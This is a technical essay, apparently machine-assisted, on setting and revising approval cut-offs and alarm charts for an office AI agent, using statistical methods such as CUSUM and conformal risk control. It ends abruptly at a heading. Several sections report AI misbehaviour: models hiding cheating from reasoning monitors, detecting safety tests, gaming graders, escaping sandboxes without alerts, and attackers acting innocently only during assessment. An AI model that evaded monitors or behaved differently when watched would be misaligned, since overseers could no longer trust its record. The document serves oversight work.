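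Separate charts detect local changes but add false alarms. If each of ten charts gives a false alarm about every 1,000 days, the company gets one about every 100 days. Martin and colleagues tested their method on smartphone data from 41 young people with unstable moods, allowing a 20% chance of a false alarm per person per week. At that rate, clinicians monitoring all 41 people would get false alarms for about eight of them each week.

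With K charts, the simplest correction is to make each chart's false alarms K times rarer. For e-detectors, Dandapanthula and Ramdas multiply the alarm level by K, which adds ln K to its logarithm, or 2.3 for ten charts. In the office, each class chart would then have a run length of 10,000 days. At ten audits a day this is again 100,000 audits, so h stays at 5.1 and the delay stays at 2,130 audits, which take 213 days for one class.

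The company can run both kinds of chart and give half of the permitted false alarms to the pooled chart, dividing the rest among the ten class charts. The pooled chart then detects a doubling across all classes in about 25 days, and a class chart detects a doubling in its class alone in about 248. The company can also review all 100 of the day's actions in a class that worries it. If it adjusts that chart's alarm level to keep false alarms equally rare, the delay falls to about 37 days.

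Charts by site and by type of harm need the same correction, even though one audit may supply data for several charts. Some of these charts will cover harms too rare for any chart to detect a change.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas also propose a less strict correction, called e-d-BH, which lowers the level charts must reach when several rise together. Suppose the company wants one false alarm per 10,000 audits of each class, or 1,000 days. One class chart alone would have to reach 100,000, but the procedure also flags two charts if both have reached 50,000, or five if all have reached 20,000. This would suit a faulty update that affects several classes. But the procedure limits only the expected share of flagged classes that are unchanged, and that limit grows in proportion to how long monitoring lasts, so an unchanged class can be flagged along with the changed ones. The charts do not have to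 be independent, which matters because all ten track the same agent. Each detector's guarantee must still hold when the company uses the data from every chart to decide when to stop.

### When the level no longer fits

A threshold calibrated on one dataset can give a very different false-alarm rate on another. Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a set of tasks containing planted text meant to hijack an agent. Thresholds set to give false alarms in at most 10% of cases gave them in 18.7% and 20.0%.

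An operator can't certify a very low rate from past data alone either. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent safe cases. By the same formula, certifying a rate of 1 in 100,000 per audit takes about 300,000. The office would need more than eight years to collect that many, so it has to rely on simulation. The simulated level can be no more reliable than the scores it is based on.

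A new model can also invalidate the alarm level. Kumar and colleagues calibrated their alarm on successful tasks and found a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, below the 10% limit. When they applied the same monitor, unchanged, to runs in which a stronger model did the planning, the false-alarm rate tripled. The monitor still partly separated failures from successes, but its old level no longer matched ordinary behaviour. They recommend recalibrating for each such change, which requires only a fresh set of successful runs. Their guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

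Designers sometimes choose a threshold without checking how much the measure varies in normal use. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that compares a user's estimated trust with an estimate of how trustworthy the system is. It intervenes when the gap exceeds 0.06 in legal tasks, 0.07 in financial tasks and 0.08 in hiring tasks. The typical gap was 0.148, so 103 of 144 logged steps (71.5%) called for intervention.

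The legal tasks had the strictest threshold because they carried the most risk, but they triggered the fewest interventions (64% of steps, against 82% for financial tasks) because their gaps were smaller. The starting values made things worse. The system used a general benchmark score of 0.925 as its initial trustworthiness, so all 15 sessions began outside the limit. This was a small prototype, and a hidden researcher supplied much of the evidence about the system, but Ding and colleagues could have found the problem beforehand by plotting the gaps from a few trial sessions.

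The unit of time can cause a similar failure. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) examines a monitor whose score rises when a coding agent runs into trouble and decays with a half-life of 150 seconds. Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs, changing only the time between actions. With gaps of one second or less, the score passed the alarm threshold in every run and stayed above it. With gaps of 60 seconds, only one run reached the threshold, and with gaps of 150 seconds, none did. The score loses about 0.5% of its value in one second but 24% in a minute, so when actions are far apart, it decays faster than new trouble can raise it.

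A CUSUM that counted actions gave the same alarms at every speed. In the small test agent that Modgil timed, the median gap between actions was 1.5 seconds, so the monitor's alarm would have sounded constantly. A later correction limits this finding to that agent, because a production system with stronger models acted more slowly. The production system's sessions were also shorter, so the monitor had too little evidence for its score to reach the maximum.

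The office CUSUM counts audits, so the agent's speed does not distort its total. But the number of days between alarms still matters to the people who answer them. If the company doubles its audits to 200 a day, a run length of 100,000 audits shrinks from 1,000 days to 500, and the company has to raise h to keep the old interval.

### Alarms that people stop answering

The most direct evidence of how too many alarms affect people comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from bedside monitors in five intensive-care units over 31 days. Experts checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and judged 89% of them false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had heard more unhelpful alarms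 in the previous two hours, though they may also have been busier at those times. Claude Code's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which fits the same pattern.

Industrial standards limit the alarm load on each person. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarms in process plants, treats about 150 alarms a day per operator as acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. It also reserves the word "alarm" for events that require a timely response. These numbers do not apply to office reviewers, for whom one alarm may start a week's inquiry, but the company should still limit the load on each person. It should count all the charts that the same reviewers are responsible for and divide their capacity among those charts.

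Warnings that require no response may have little effect. In the *CRiDiT* sessions, a standard message asked over-trusting users to check the chatbot's output. When this message was the only intervention, the user's estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the message's frequency or its generic wording explained this.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, expect balancing sensitivity against workload to become harder as AI systems and their monitors grow. They also cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The office company should therefore give clients and staff an easy way to report harm, and investigate serious reports at once, even if every chart is below its alarm level.

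## When the log cannot support a revision

Months without an alarm on the office agent's charts are weak support for loosening the cut-off if the log contains too few outcomes to rule out the harm in question, or if the agent would behave differently with fewer people watching.

### What a clean record rules out

If each action has a probability p of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance that n actions are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is ln 20, or about 3. A company that finds no harm in n audited actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this result, known as the rule of three, in 1983.

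| Harm rate to rule out | Harmless audits needed | Time at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 1.5 days |
| 0.5% | 600 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 82 years |

The 3 becomes 4.7 if reviewers find one harmful action and 6.3 if they find two. Even a fairly safe agent often fails to produce a clean record. If the true harm rate is 0.25%, half the rate the company wants to rule out, the chance that all 600 audited actions are harmless is 22%.

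The company must choose in advance when to start counting. If it restarts the count after each incident, it will eventually record 600 harmless audits in a row, whatever the harm rate. At a rate of exactly 0.5%, this takes about 38 days on average.

The audits must also cover enough of the actions that the revision would affect. About a tenth of the office agent's unapproved actions score between 0.01 and 0.02, so 600 uniformly chosen audits include about 60 of them. Even if all 60 are harmless, the harm rate near the cut-off could still be 5%, above the tolerated 2%. The log also has no outcomes for actions above the cut-off that reviewers refused.

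Even when a log contains some harmful actions, the next action may fail in a way nobody has seen. A classic estimate of that probability, from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 9,000 audits turned up four such kinds, the probability would be about 1 in 2,250. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on this probability that stays valid however often testers check it, so they can stop once it is low enough. The simplest version requires every input to come independently from the same distribution, so its bound would not apply to an agent whose work has since changed.

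### Why catastrophic limits are different

Suppose the worst thing the office agent could do is delete every client's records, and the company tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of this per action. Even if the company fully reviewed all 1,000 actions a day, it would need more than eight years to rule out a higher rate, and the agent's model would have changed many times by then.

A supplier with a million actions a day across all its customers could log three million harmless ones in three days. By the rule of three, that log is still consistent with a harm rate of one in a million, at which a customer would lose its records about once a day. A clean log of any length is likewise consistent with up to three expected harms over the next period of the same length. To show that the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is at most 1%, the supplier would need 300 clean years at the same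 volume, so no realistic log can justify loosening a limit on catastrophic harm.

Kaur reaches a similar conclusion by asking how far a record without harm should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with a given harm rate and the other with half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless trials can't double the odds in favour of the lower one. Kaur doesn't say which harms are that rare, because nobody has good estimates, but argues that judging any that are requires other evidence.

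Deliberate attempts to make the agent fail can be much more informative than ordinary trials. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that brings out the harm in 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If one attempt produces no harm, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary trials without harm to shift the odds as much between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and one of 1 in 2,000. However, the 90% and 10% figures are difficult to establish because this requires trying the procedure on systems already known to be unsafe.

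### Near misses and precursors

A near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not, and a precursor is an event that must happen before a particular harm can. Both are more common than the harm itself, so charting them can reveal deterioration sooner, but they are much less useful for showing that an agent is safe.

Suppose an outsider could steal money only by planting an instruction in the agent's mail that the agent then followed. In 9,000 audits, reviewers find no thefts and ten planted instructions, all of which the agent ignored. The absence of thefts alone puts the theft rate below 1 in 3,000. The ten instructions don't improve on this bound, because they show only that the agent follows fewer than about one in four.

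The company can set a tighter limit on the theft rate by staging the precursor in a sandbox. If the agent ignores all 368 planted instructions, the company can be 97.5% confident that it follows fewer than 1% of such instructions. From the audits, the company can be equally confident that the agent meets such an instruction in fewer than 0.2% of its actions. Multiplying the two limits gives a theft rate below about 1 in 49,000, with 95% confidence. To show the same from audits alone, the company would need about 147,000 audits with no thefts, which would take four years.

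Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, extend this reasoning to harms that need several steps. They start an agent from a prepared state just before each step and count how often it succeeds. How much a record without successes proves depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when it fails. If it has to start over, its chance of completing k steps in B attempts is at most (B − k + 1) times the product of the steps' success probabilities. If it keeps its progress, it can retry each step until it succeeds, so the risk grows much faster with B.

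One of their examples has four steps, each tested ten times without success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing all four steps within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results support that limit for only 10 attempts. By their formula, covering 1,000 attempts at 95% confidence would take 13 failed tests of each step if the agent starts over and 1,069 if it keeps its progress. An office agent that saves drafts and notes between sessions is closer to the case where progress is kept.

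These results assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests can't check this assumption. It fails if the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose one agent in a hundred has a fault that makes every step succeed, and the others never succeed at any. Tests on fresh agents would find a 1% success rate for each of two steps. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

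Lowering the number of near misses may not lower the number of harms. If the company installed a mail filter that removed clumsy planted instructions but missed skilful ones, near misses would fall sharply while the thefts that matter stayed as likely as before. Kaur borrows a condition from drug trials, where a substitute measure such as blood pressure supports claims about deaths only if it predicts deaths in the patients concerned. The company should therefore be able to show that past changes in near misses went with changes in harm, which it can't do for a harm that has never happened.

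### When behaviour depends on being watched

The calculations so far assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the log. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) drops that assumption and considers an attacker who leaves a system alone during an assessment and interferes only after the system has passed. Until then, the assessor sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two apart.

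Singh proves a lower bound on the harm this allows. Suppose the assessment passes ordinary systems with probability at least 1 − γ, and H actions then run uninspected. If interference raises the harm rate from p to v, the expected number of extra harms is at least H(v − p)(1 − γ). For the office agent, if 10,000 actions run uninspected, the harm rate rises from 0.5% to 5% and the pass rate is 95%, this minimum is about 430 extra harmful actions. A stricter test lowers the minimum only if it also fails more ordinary systems.

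Singh tried this on a simulated banking agent. All 48 runs passed the assessment, and each then continued for four more tasks, once with the attack and once without it. Of the 192 tasks with the attack, 96 ended in a security violation, compared with none of the 191 without it. An attacker may not need to see the result. A language model that received only unreliable hints about whether inspection had ended put the probability that it had at 7% on average during inspection and 74% afterwards.

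The remedy is to keep inspecting and to be able to withdraw permission. Singh's revocation test is a version of the bets against a fixed harm rate, with $1 split equally among H bets, each suited to a different harm rate r_j above the reference rate p₀. After t outcomes, K of them harmful, the total is

M = (1/H) Σ (r_j/p₀)^K × ((1 − r_j)/(1 − p₀))^(t − K).

If M reaches 1/α, the system stops permanently. As with the earlier bets, the probability of a false alarm within H outcomes is at most α as long as the chance of harm never exceeds p₀, even if the outcomes are not independent.

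The test also limits the damage before the alarm, even if the attacker knows the rule and watches M. In every possible sequence of outcomes, the number of harms beyond what p₀ predicts is at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

With 100 tasks, a reference rate of 22.5% and α at 5%, the formula gives about 21.6 extra harms, and the best possible attack achieves 13.7. A monitor with a single bet, designed for one harm rate, allows 35.2. A steady increase too small for this monitor to detect can continue indefinitely, with the extra harm growing in proportion to time. The office CUSUM has the same weakness.

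For rare harms, the formula is too loose to be useful. Over a year of office audits at a reference rate of 0.5%, it gives a limit of about 1,075 extra harmful actions, although only 183 harmful actions are expected. Calculating the limit directly from M for this harm rate lowers it to about 75. Since the company audits a tenth of the agent's actions, this corresponds to roughly 750 extra harmful actions in all before the alarm.

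In a live trial with 48 runs of up to 24 tasks, the revocation test reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per run against an attacker who knew the rule and could see M. It stopped 45 of the runs and gave no false alarms in 48 runs without an attack. But the average run also completed only 12.2 tasks instead of 24, and at the original violation rate, that alone would have reduced violations to about 6.1 per run.

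The guarantee does not cover some harm. If the office agent's real harm rate is 0.3% and the company registers 0.5% as the reference, an attacker can add about 730 harmful actions a year without producing any evidence against the reference. The guarantee also requires trustworthy outcome labels. An alarm comes after the harmful action that triggers it, so it cannot prevent an action that destroys the client records in one step.

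### Signals that improve while behaviour does not

A company can make its own log misleading by training or tuning its agent to improve some signal, because the signal can then improve without any improvement in the behaviour it is meant to measure.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026) gives the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of cheating that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned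 cheating about as often at the end as at the start. Anyone counting admissions of cheating in the penalized run would have reported a large improvement. That run was small and was not part of any released model.

OpenAI had found something similar in *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025). Rewarding a model for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor improved its behaviour under light optimization pressure, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and hid its intentions.

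The office company could make the same mistake without training anything. If it rewrites the agent's prompt every month so that its judge model flags fewer actions, it may end up with actions that only look harmless to the judge. It should keep at least one set of outcome labels, such as the random human audits, that nobody uses to tune the agent.

### Models that suspect a test

A newer worry is that models recognise when people are testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

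The institute's technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. One experiment tested monitors that, like an action log, cover an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Researchers told models to break out of several simulated sandboxes. In the weakest one, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. With its usual safeguards off, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

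It is less clear how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being evaluated. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), whom Singh cites, found that evaluation awareness had only a limited effect. But *why do models task game*, a 2026 study of models that satisfy a grader without doing the task properly, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's decision to do so depended on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability.

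The office agent may recognise sandbox trials, including the 368 staged instructions, as tests and behave better in them. Random audits of real work are less exposed to this problem, because the agent can't single out the audited actions for better behaviour if reviewers choose them after they have run. But the log still shows only how the agent behaves when a tenth of its actions get a full review, so it may not show how the agent would behave under a looser limit with fewer audits.

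### Where a long record is the best evidence

These objections apply mainly to rare harms and hidden behaviour. For frequent harms, a clean record is strong evidence, and Kaur criticises the view that such results are close to worthless. Suppose the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A record of 520 harmless trials shifts the odds about 14-fold towards the lower rate. One harmful action among the 520 still shifts them about sevenfold towards the lower rate, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five, so a company that tightened its cut-off after that one incident would be acting against its own evidence.

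An operating log also has an advantage over pre-deployment tests because its actions come from real work, while test designers have to guess what users will ask for. Few researchers study how long test results stay valid. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and found only 14 that deal mainly with validity over time.

If the harm is also reversible, a mistaken revision does little damage. Suppose the company loosens the limit on meeting invitations and the agent starts inviting the wrong colleagues. Reviewers would notice within days, and the company could apologise and restore the old limit. Refusing to learn from the log in such cases also wastes time on needless approvals.

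### Sorting the limits

The company can sort its limits by asking four questions about each one:

1. Is the tolerated risk large enough to check? Three divided by that risk should be well below the number of relevant random audits that one version of the system will receive.
2. Could the company undo or absorb all the harm that might occur before an alarm?
3. Do the outcome labels come from a source that the agent can't influence and that nobody uses to tune it?
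4. Will audits continue at the same rate after the revision?

If all four answers are yes, outcomes may be grounds for loosening or tightening the cut-off. If any answer is no, they may be grounds only for tightening it. Here is how three limits would come out, assuming that the last two answers are yes and that each version runs for 90 days:

| Harm | Tolerated risk | Harmless audits needed | Relevant audits in 90 days | Reversible? | Outcomes may |
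|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting invitation to the wrong colleague | 2% | 150 | 2,700 | Yes | Loosen or tighten |
| Confidential file sent to an outsider | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | No | Only tighten |
| All client records deleted | 1 in a million | 3 million | 9,000 | No | Only tighten |

The company could audit four times as many file transfers to reach the 6,000 it needs. Even then, the limit on confidential files would stay in the "only tighten" group, because the company cannot undo the disclosure once an outsider has read a file.

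## Deciding what to change after an alarm

Suppose the office agent's CUSUM climbs for 21 days and reaches its alarm level of 5.1. Since the CUSUM was last at zero, reviewers have audited 2,100 actions and found 23 harmful ones, although the scores predicted only about 10.5. The odds of harm may have doubled, the reviewers may have become stricter, or the company may have had bad luck. Moving the cut-off is the right response to only some of these causes.

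### The order of inquiry

The company should check the labels first, because every later step depends on them. Two reviewers who haven't seen the earlier verdicts judge the 23 actions again, using the definition of harm from the reference period. The anchor set, the old actions with agreed verdicts, shows whether reviewers have become stricter in general. If five of the 23 actions are found to be harmless, the total drops from about 5.5 to about 2.0, which no longer triggers the alarm.

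The next things to check are the version numbers of the agent's model, the scoring model, the prompts and the tools. A release shortly before the rise may have caused it, but a company that changes something every week will have a release before every alarm. Running the same tasks in a sandbox under the old and new versions is a better test.

The company then looks for which class of action the extra harm occurred in. Banks do the same when their losses exceed what their risk models predict. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) recommends splitting the results by trading unit to find the source of a problem. Suppose file transfers account for a fifth of predicted harm, so the scores predicted about two harmful transfers among the 2,100 audits. If the audits found 14, that would leave nine harmful actions in all other classes,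 where the scores predicted about eight, so the problem would be in transfers. A smaller excess could be chance, since the worst of ten classes will usually look bad even when the scores are accurate.

The fourth step is to estimate when the change began. The best-fitting date is the last day the total was zero, but it can be wrong by many days because reviewers find only about one harmful action a day. The company should list everything that changed in the surrounding weeks, including new clients, new sharing settings and new reviewers.

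The 23 harmful actions don't reliably show how large the change is. Even without bias, they would be consistent with odds from 1.4 to 3.3 times what the scores imply. They also tend to overstate the change, because the chart raises an alarm only after an unusually bad run, and the estimated start date is the one that makes the run look worst. As a result, the log before a false alarm looks much like the log after a real doubling of the odds.

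Fresh audits avoid this bias. If reviewers check all 1,000 unapproved actions a day for five days, they should find about 25 harmful ones if nothing has changed and about 50 if the harmful rate has doubled. They have less than a 2% chance of finding 37 or more if nothing has changed, and about a 2% chance of finding fewer than 37 if the rate has doubled.

| What the inquiry finds | Response |
|---|---|
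| Reviewers or the judge model became stricter | Correct the labels, rerun the chart and leave the cut-off alone |
| The old version does less harm on the same tasks | Roll back to it |
| Scores are wrong by a regular amount, overall or in one class | Recalibrate the score, and move the cut-off until that is done |
| The score no longer separates harmful actions from harmless ones | Replace the scoring model, and hold more actions meanwhile |
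| Harm or review now costs a different amount, or people's priorities have changed | Reconsider the tolerated risk |
| Fresh audits match the reference | Leave everything as it was |

An alarm alone does not justify raising the tolerated risk. If keeping harm below 2% requires too many approvals, the people who set the limit can raise it openly, but they should not present the change as a correction to the score.

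### Recalibrating the score or moving the cut-off

Suppose the fresh audits confirm that the odds of harm have doubled at every score. An action scored 0.02 now has a true risk of about 3.9%. If r is the tolerated risk and δ the factor by which the odds have risen, the cut-off that restores the limit is

r / (r + δ(1 − r)).

With r at 0.02 and δ at 2, the new cut-off is 0.02/1.98, or about 0.0101. The company can instead leave the cut-off at 0.02 and add 0.69 to the log-odds of every score, and the gate would hold exactly the same actions.

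Lowering the cut-off is quicker, but the scores stay wrong, so the CUSUM keeps climbing and anyone who reads a score as a probability is misled. Recalibration fixes both problems and makes the cut-off equal the tolerated risk again, so later changes are easier to check. The company can therefore lower the cut-off at once, recalibrate when it has enough data, and then return the cut-off to 0.02. If it forgets the last step, it will hold every action with a true risk above about 1%.

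Recalibration can also correct errors that differ by class or score. If only file transfers have become riskier, lowering the cut-off for every class would also hold back harmless invitations. If low scores are too low and high scores too high, moving the cut-off corrects the gate at one point but leaves every other score wrong.

Neither remedy helps much if the score separates harmful from harmless cases poorly. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that interrupt a language model when a score suggests its solution to a maths problem is wrong. They calibrated a threshold for each of two scores. With about 30% false alarms allowed, the score from a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while the score based on the language model's confidence in its own words caught about half.

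Restoring the 2% limit still leaves the office agent doing more harm than it did before its harm rate doubled. About 100 of its unapproved actions a day score between 0.01 and 0.02, with an average of 0.015. Holding these for review prevents about three of the ten harmful actions a day, if reviewers catch them all. The other 900 actions still do harm about seven times a day, compared with five for all 1,000 before the doubling. If that is too much, the company needs to set a limit on total harm or remove the cause.

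### When harm is rarer than predicted

Scores can also overstate risk. If the odds of harm are half what the scores imply, an action scored 0.02 has a true risk of about 1%, and the formula gives a new cut-off of 0.0392.

The evidence is weaker, however, because a missing harmful action carries less information than an extra one. With the same average run length of 100,000 audits, the shift-down chart takes about 47 days to detect a halving, compared with 21 days for a doubling. The apparent improvement may also come from a problem, such as reviewers missing more harm, labels arriving later, or an agent being tuned to satisfy its judge.

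Extending the halving to 0.0392 also assumes that the score is wrong by the same factor in a range that the random audits don't cover. A first step to 0.03 would let through 60 more actions a day, with a true risk of at most 1.5% if the halving holds that far. The company should test that assumption in a sandbox first, including on the ten actions a day that reviewers refuse.

If harm is rarer because the agent improved, recalibrating the score has the same effect on the gate as raising the cut-off. Recalibration therefore needs the same evidence, even though the cut-off stays at 0.02.

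### Conformal risk control

The formula for the new cut-off assumes that the company knows δ. Two statistical methods choose a cut-off directly from labelled cases and don't need calibrated scores.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from a set of n cases and a loss for each case at every possible cut-off. For the office gate, the loss is 1 if an action would run without approval and do harm, and 0 otherwise. The company picks the loosest cut-off at which

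(total loss in the n cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted average loss. With 3,000 audited actions and α at 0.5%, that is the loosest cut-off that lets through at most 14 harmful ones.

The proof starts with a hypothetical case where the next action and its outcome would already be in the data. The company could then choose the loosest cut-off with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next action is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is at most α. Since the company doesn't know the outcome, the formula uses the worst possible loss, 1, which can only make the cut-off stricter.

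Besides exchangeability, the method requires that losses have a known maximum and never fall when the gate becomes looser. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the last condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. An agent that responds to a refusal by trying something worse could break this condition, because a stricter gate would then cause harm that a looser one would not.

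The guarantee also holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states that this average is taken over both the new case and the random draw of calibration data. In a test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model could miss. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the limit.

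After an alarm, the main difficulty is that older cases no longer represent current ones. If only the mix of actions has changed, the company can give more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become more common. If the same action now has a different chance of causing harm, the company needs cases from after the change.

### Learn then Test

A company may want confidence in the particular cut-off it is about to use. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test each candidate cut-off by first assuming that it is too risky. The company adopts the cut-off only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption.

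Suppose the office company wants at most 1% of actions run without approval to be harmful, and accepts a 10% chance of choosing a cut-off that breaks this limit. It uses the 5,000 fresh audits to test four cut-offs, from strictest to loosest. Each cut-off's p-value is the probability of finding so few harmful actions if the true rate were exactly 1%.

| Cut-off | Actions at or below it | Harmful | Observed rate | p-value | Result |
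|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,300 | 16 | 0.48% | under 0.1% | Passes |
| 0.010 | 4,500 | 35 | 0.78% | 7% | Passes |
| 0.015 | 4,800 | 42 | 0.88% | 21% | Fails, so testing stops |
| 0.020 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.00% | – | Not tested |

The company adopts a cut-off of 0.010. If it had chosen the loosest cut-off whose observed rate was at most 1%, it would have kept 0.020, where the true rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below.

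Testing several cut-offs doesn't raise the error probability here. The company can certify a cut-off that is too risky only if the first such cut-off in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The company must choose the order before it sees the data. If the candidates have no natural order, it can divide the 10% among them, which is also valid but makes each test stricter.

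Learn then Test can be used even if the risk does not rise steadily as the gate becomes looser. For example, the harm rate among allowed actions can fall when a looser gate adds many safe ones. The method assumes that cases are independent and come from the same distribution as future actions. To certify a 2% limit with 90% confidence, the company needs at least 114 allowed actions, even if all are harmless.

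Both methods limit average risk, while the company's tolerated risk applies to every action. In the table, a cut-off of 0.020 gives an average harm rate of 1%, but the 500 actions scored above 0.010 did harm 3% of the time. The company therefore also has to check the actions just below its new cut-off. Of the 1,200 that scored between 0.005 and 0.010, 19 (1.6%) did harm.

Schirmer and colleagues suggest using a method with a high-probability guarantee, such as Learn then Test, when a single violation would have serious consequences and calibration data is plentiful. In their experiments, conformal risk control allowed a less cautious threshold and caught more unsafe outputs at the same limit on false alarms.

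### How often simple cut-offs fail

In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) compared three ways of choosing a cut-off. They used fast decision models and other classifiers on six datasets covering content moderation, agent safety and document filtering. The risk was the share of allowed cases that the system should have stopped, or of discarded documents that it should have kept. They set six risk budgets between 5% and 50% for each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, giving 282 settings.

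| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk | Over budget | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: set the cut-off equal to the budget | 250 | 105 (42.0%) | 7.09 |
| Empirical: choose a cut-off within budget on past data | 209 | 108 (51.7%) | 1.17 |
| Learn then Test, with a 10% error level | 153 | 12 (7.8%) | 0.10 |

The naive rule would work if the scores were calibrated. The empirical rule went over budget more often than the naive rule but by much less. The naive rule's excess reached 73 percentage points in the worst setting. The size of the excess matters more than how often it occurs, because a rule set to meet the budget exactly will exceed it about half the time on a fresh test sample.

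Learn then Test mostly stayed within budget, partly because it often certified no cut-off. This happened in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 at the 5% budget. Without a cut-off, the system had to block every input or keep every document. The office company could send everything to reviewers instead.

The naive rule could also be too cautious. On one moderation dataset with a 15% risk budget, it let a model called Jev accept 68.7% of harmless prompts, with a risk of 3.3%. Learn then Test raised acceptance to 96.8%, with a risk of 12.8%. In each dataset, between 44% and 67% of the test cases belonged to the class the system was meant to catch or keep, so the exact failure rates may not apply to an office where harm is rare.

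Messoudi and Mansar also prove that a good overall calibration score is not enough, because the risk among allowed cases equals their average score plus the average error of those scores. Calibration elsewhere on the scale does not affect that risk.

### Agents that take many steps

An office agent may search for a file, copy figures from it and email them to a client. Each step may score below the cut-off while the whole task is too risky. *ToolChain-CRC* therefore applies conformal risk control to complete runs. It combines the step scores S₁, S₂ and so on into one score for the run:

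1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)⋯

Ten steps that each score 0.005 give a combined score of about 0.049. The guarantee holds even if the steps within a run depend on one another, as long as whole runs are exchangeable.

The method can catch failures that a check of the final answer misses, such as a fluent email based on the wrong file. In a test with an agent that retrieved text and used simple tools, the target risk was 8%. After the tasks became harder, the risk was 35.5% for a rule calibrated on final answers, 22.9% for a fixed rule calibrated on whole runs, and 5.5% for the full method, which also gave more weight to similar past runs. The full method intervened in 86.4% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for the final-answer rule.

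The paper defines risk as the share of all runs that the system accepts and that then fail. The system accepted 13.6% of runs, so if the test's 5.5% risk uses this definition, about 40% of accepted runs failed. A company that wants accepted runs to be safe should limit the failure rate among them, as Messoudi and Mansar do.

*ToolChain-CRC* also records where failures occur. In this test, retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder tasks and tools failed in 54.5%, so a company would repair retrieval before adjusting a threshold. The paper extends the guarantee to drift by adding a margin for how far current runs differ from past ones. In a separate test, the median margin after the change was 0.675, which, added to a target of 0.08, permits a failure rate of about 75%. The company would therefore need new calibration runs.

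### Tighten at once, loosen slowly

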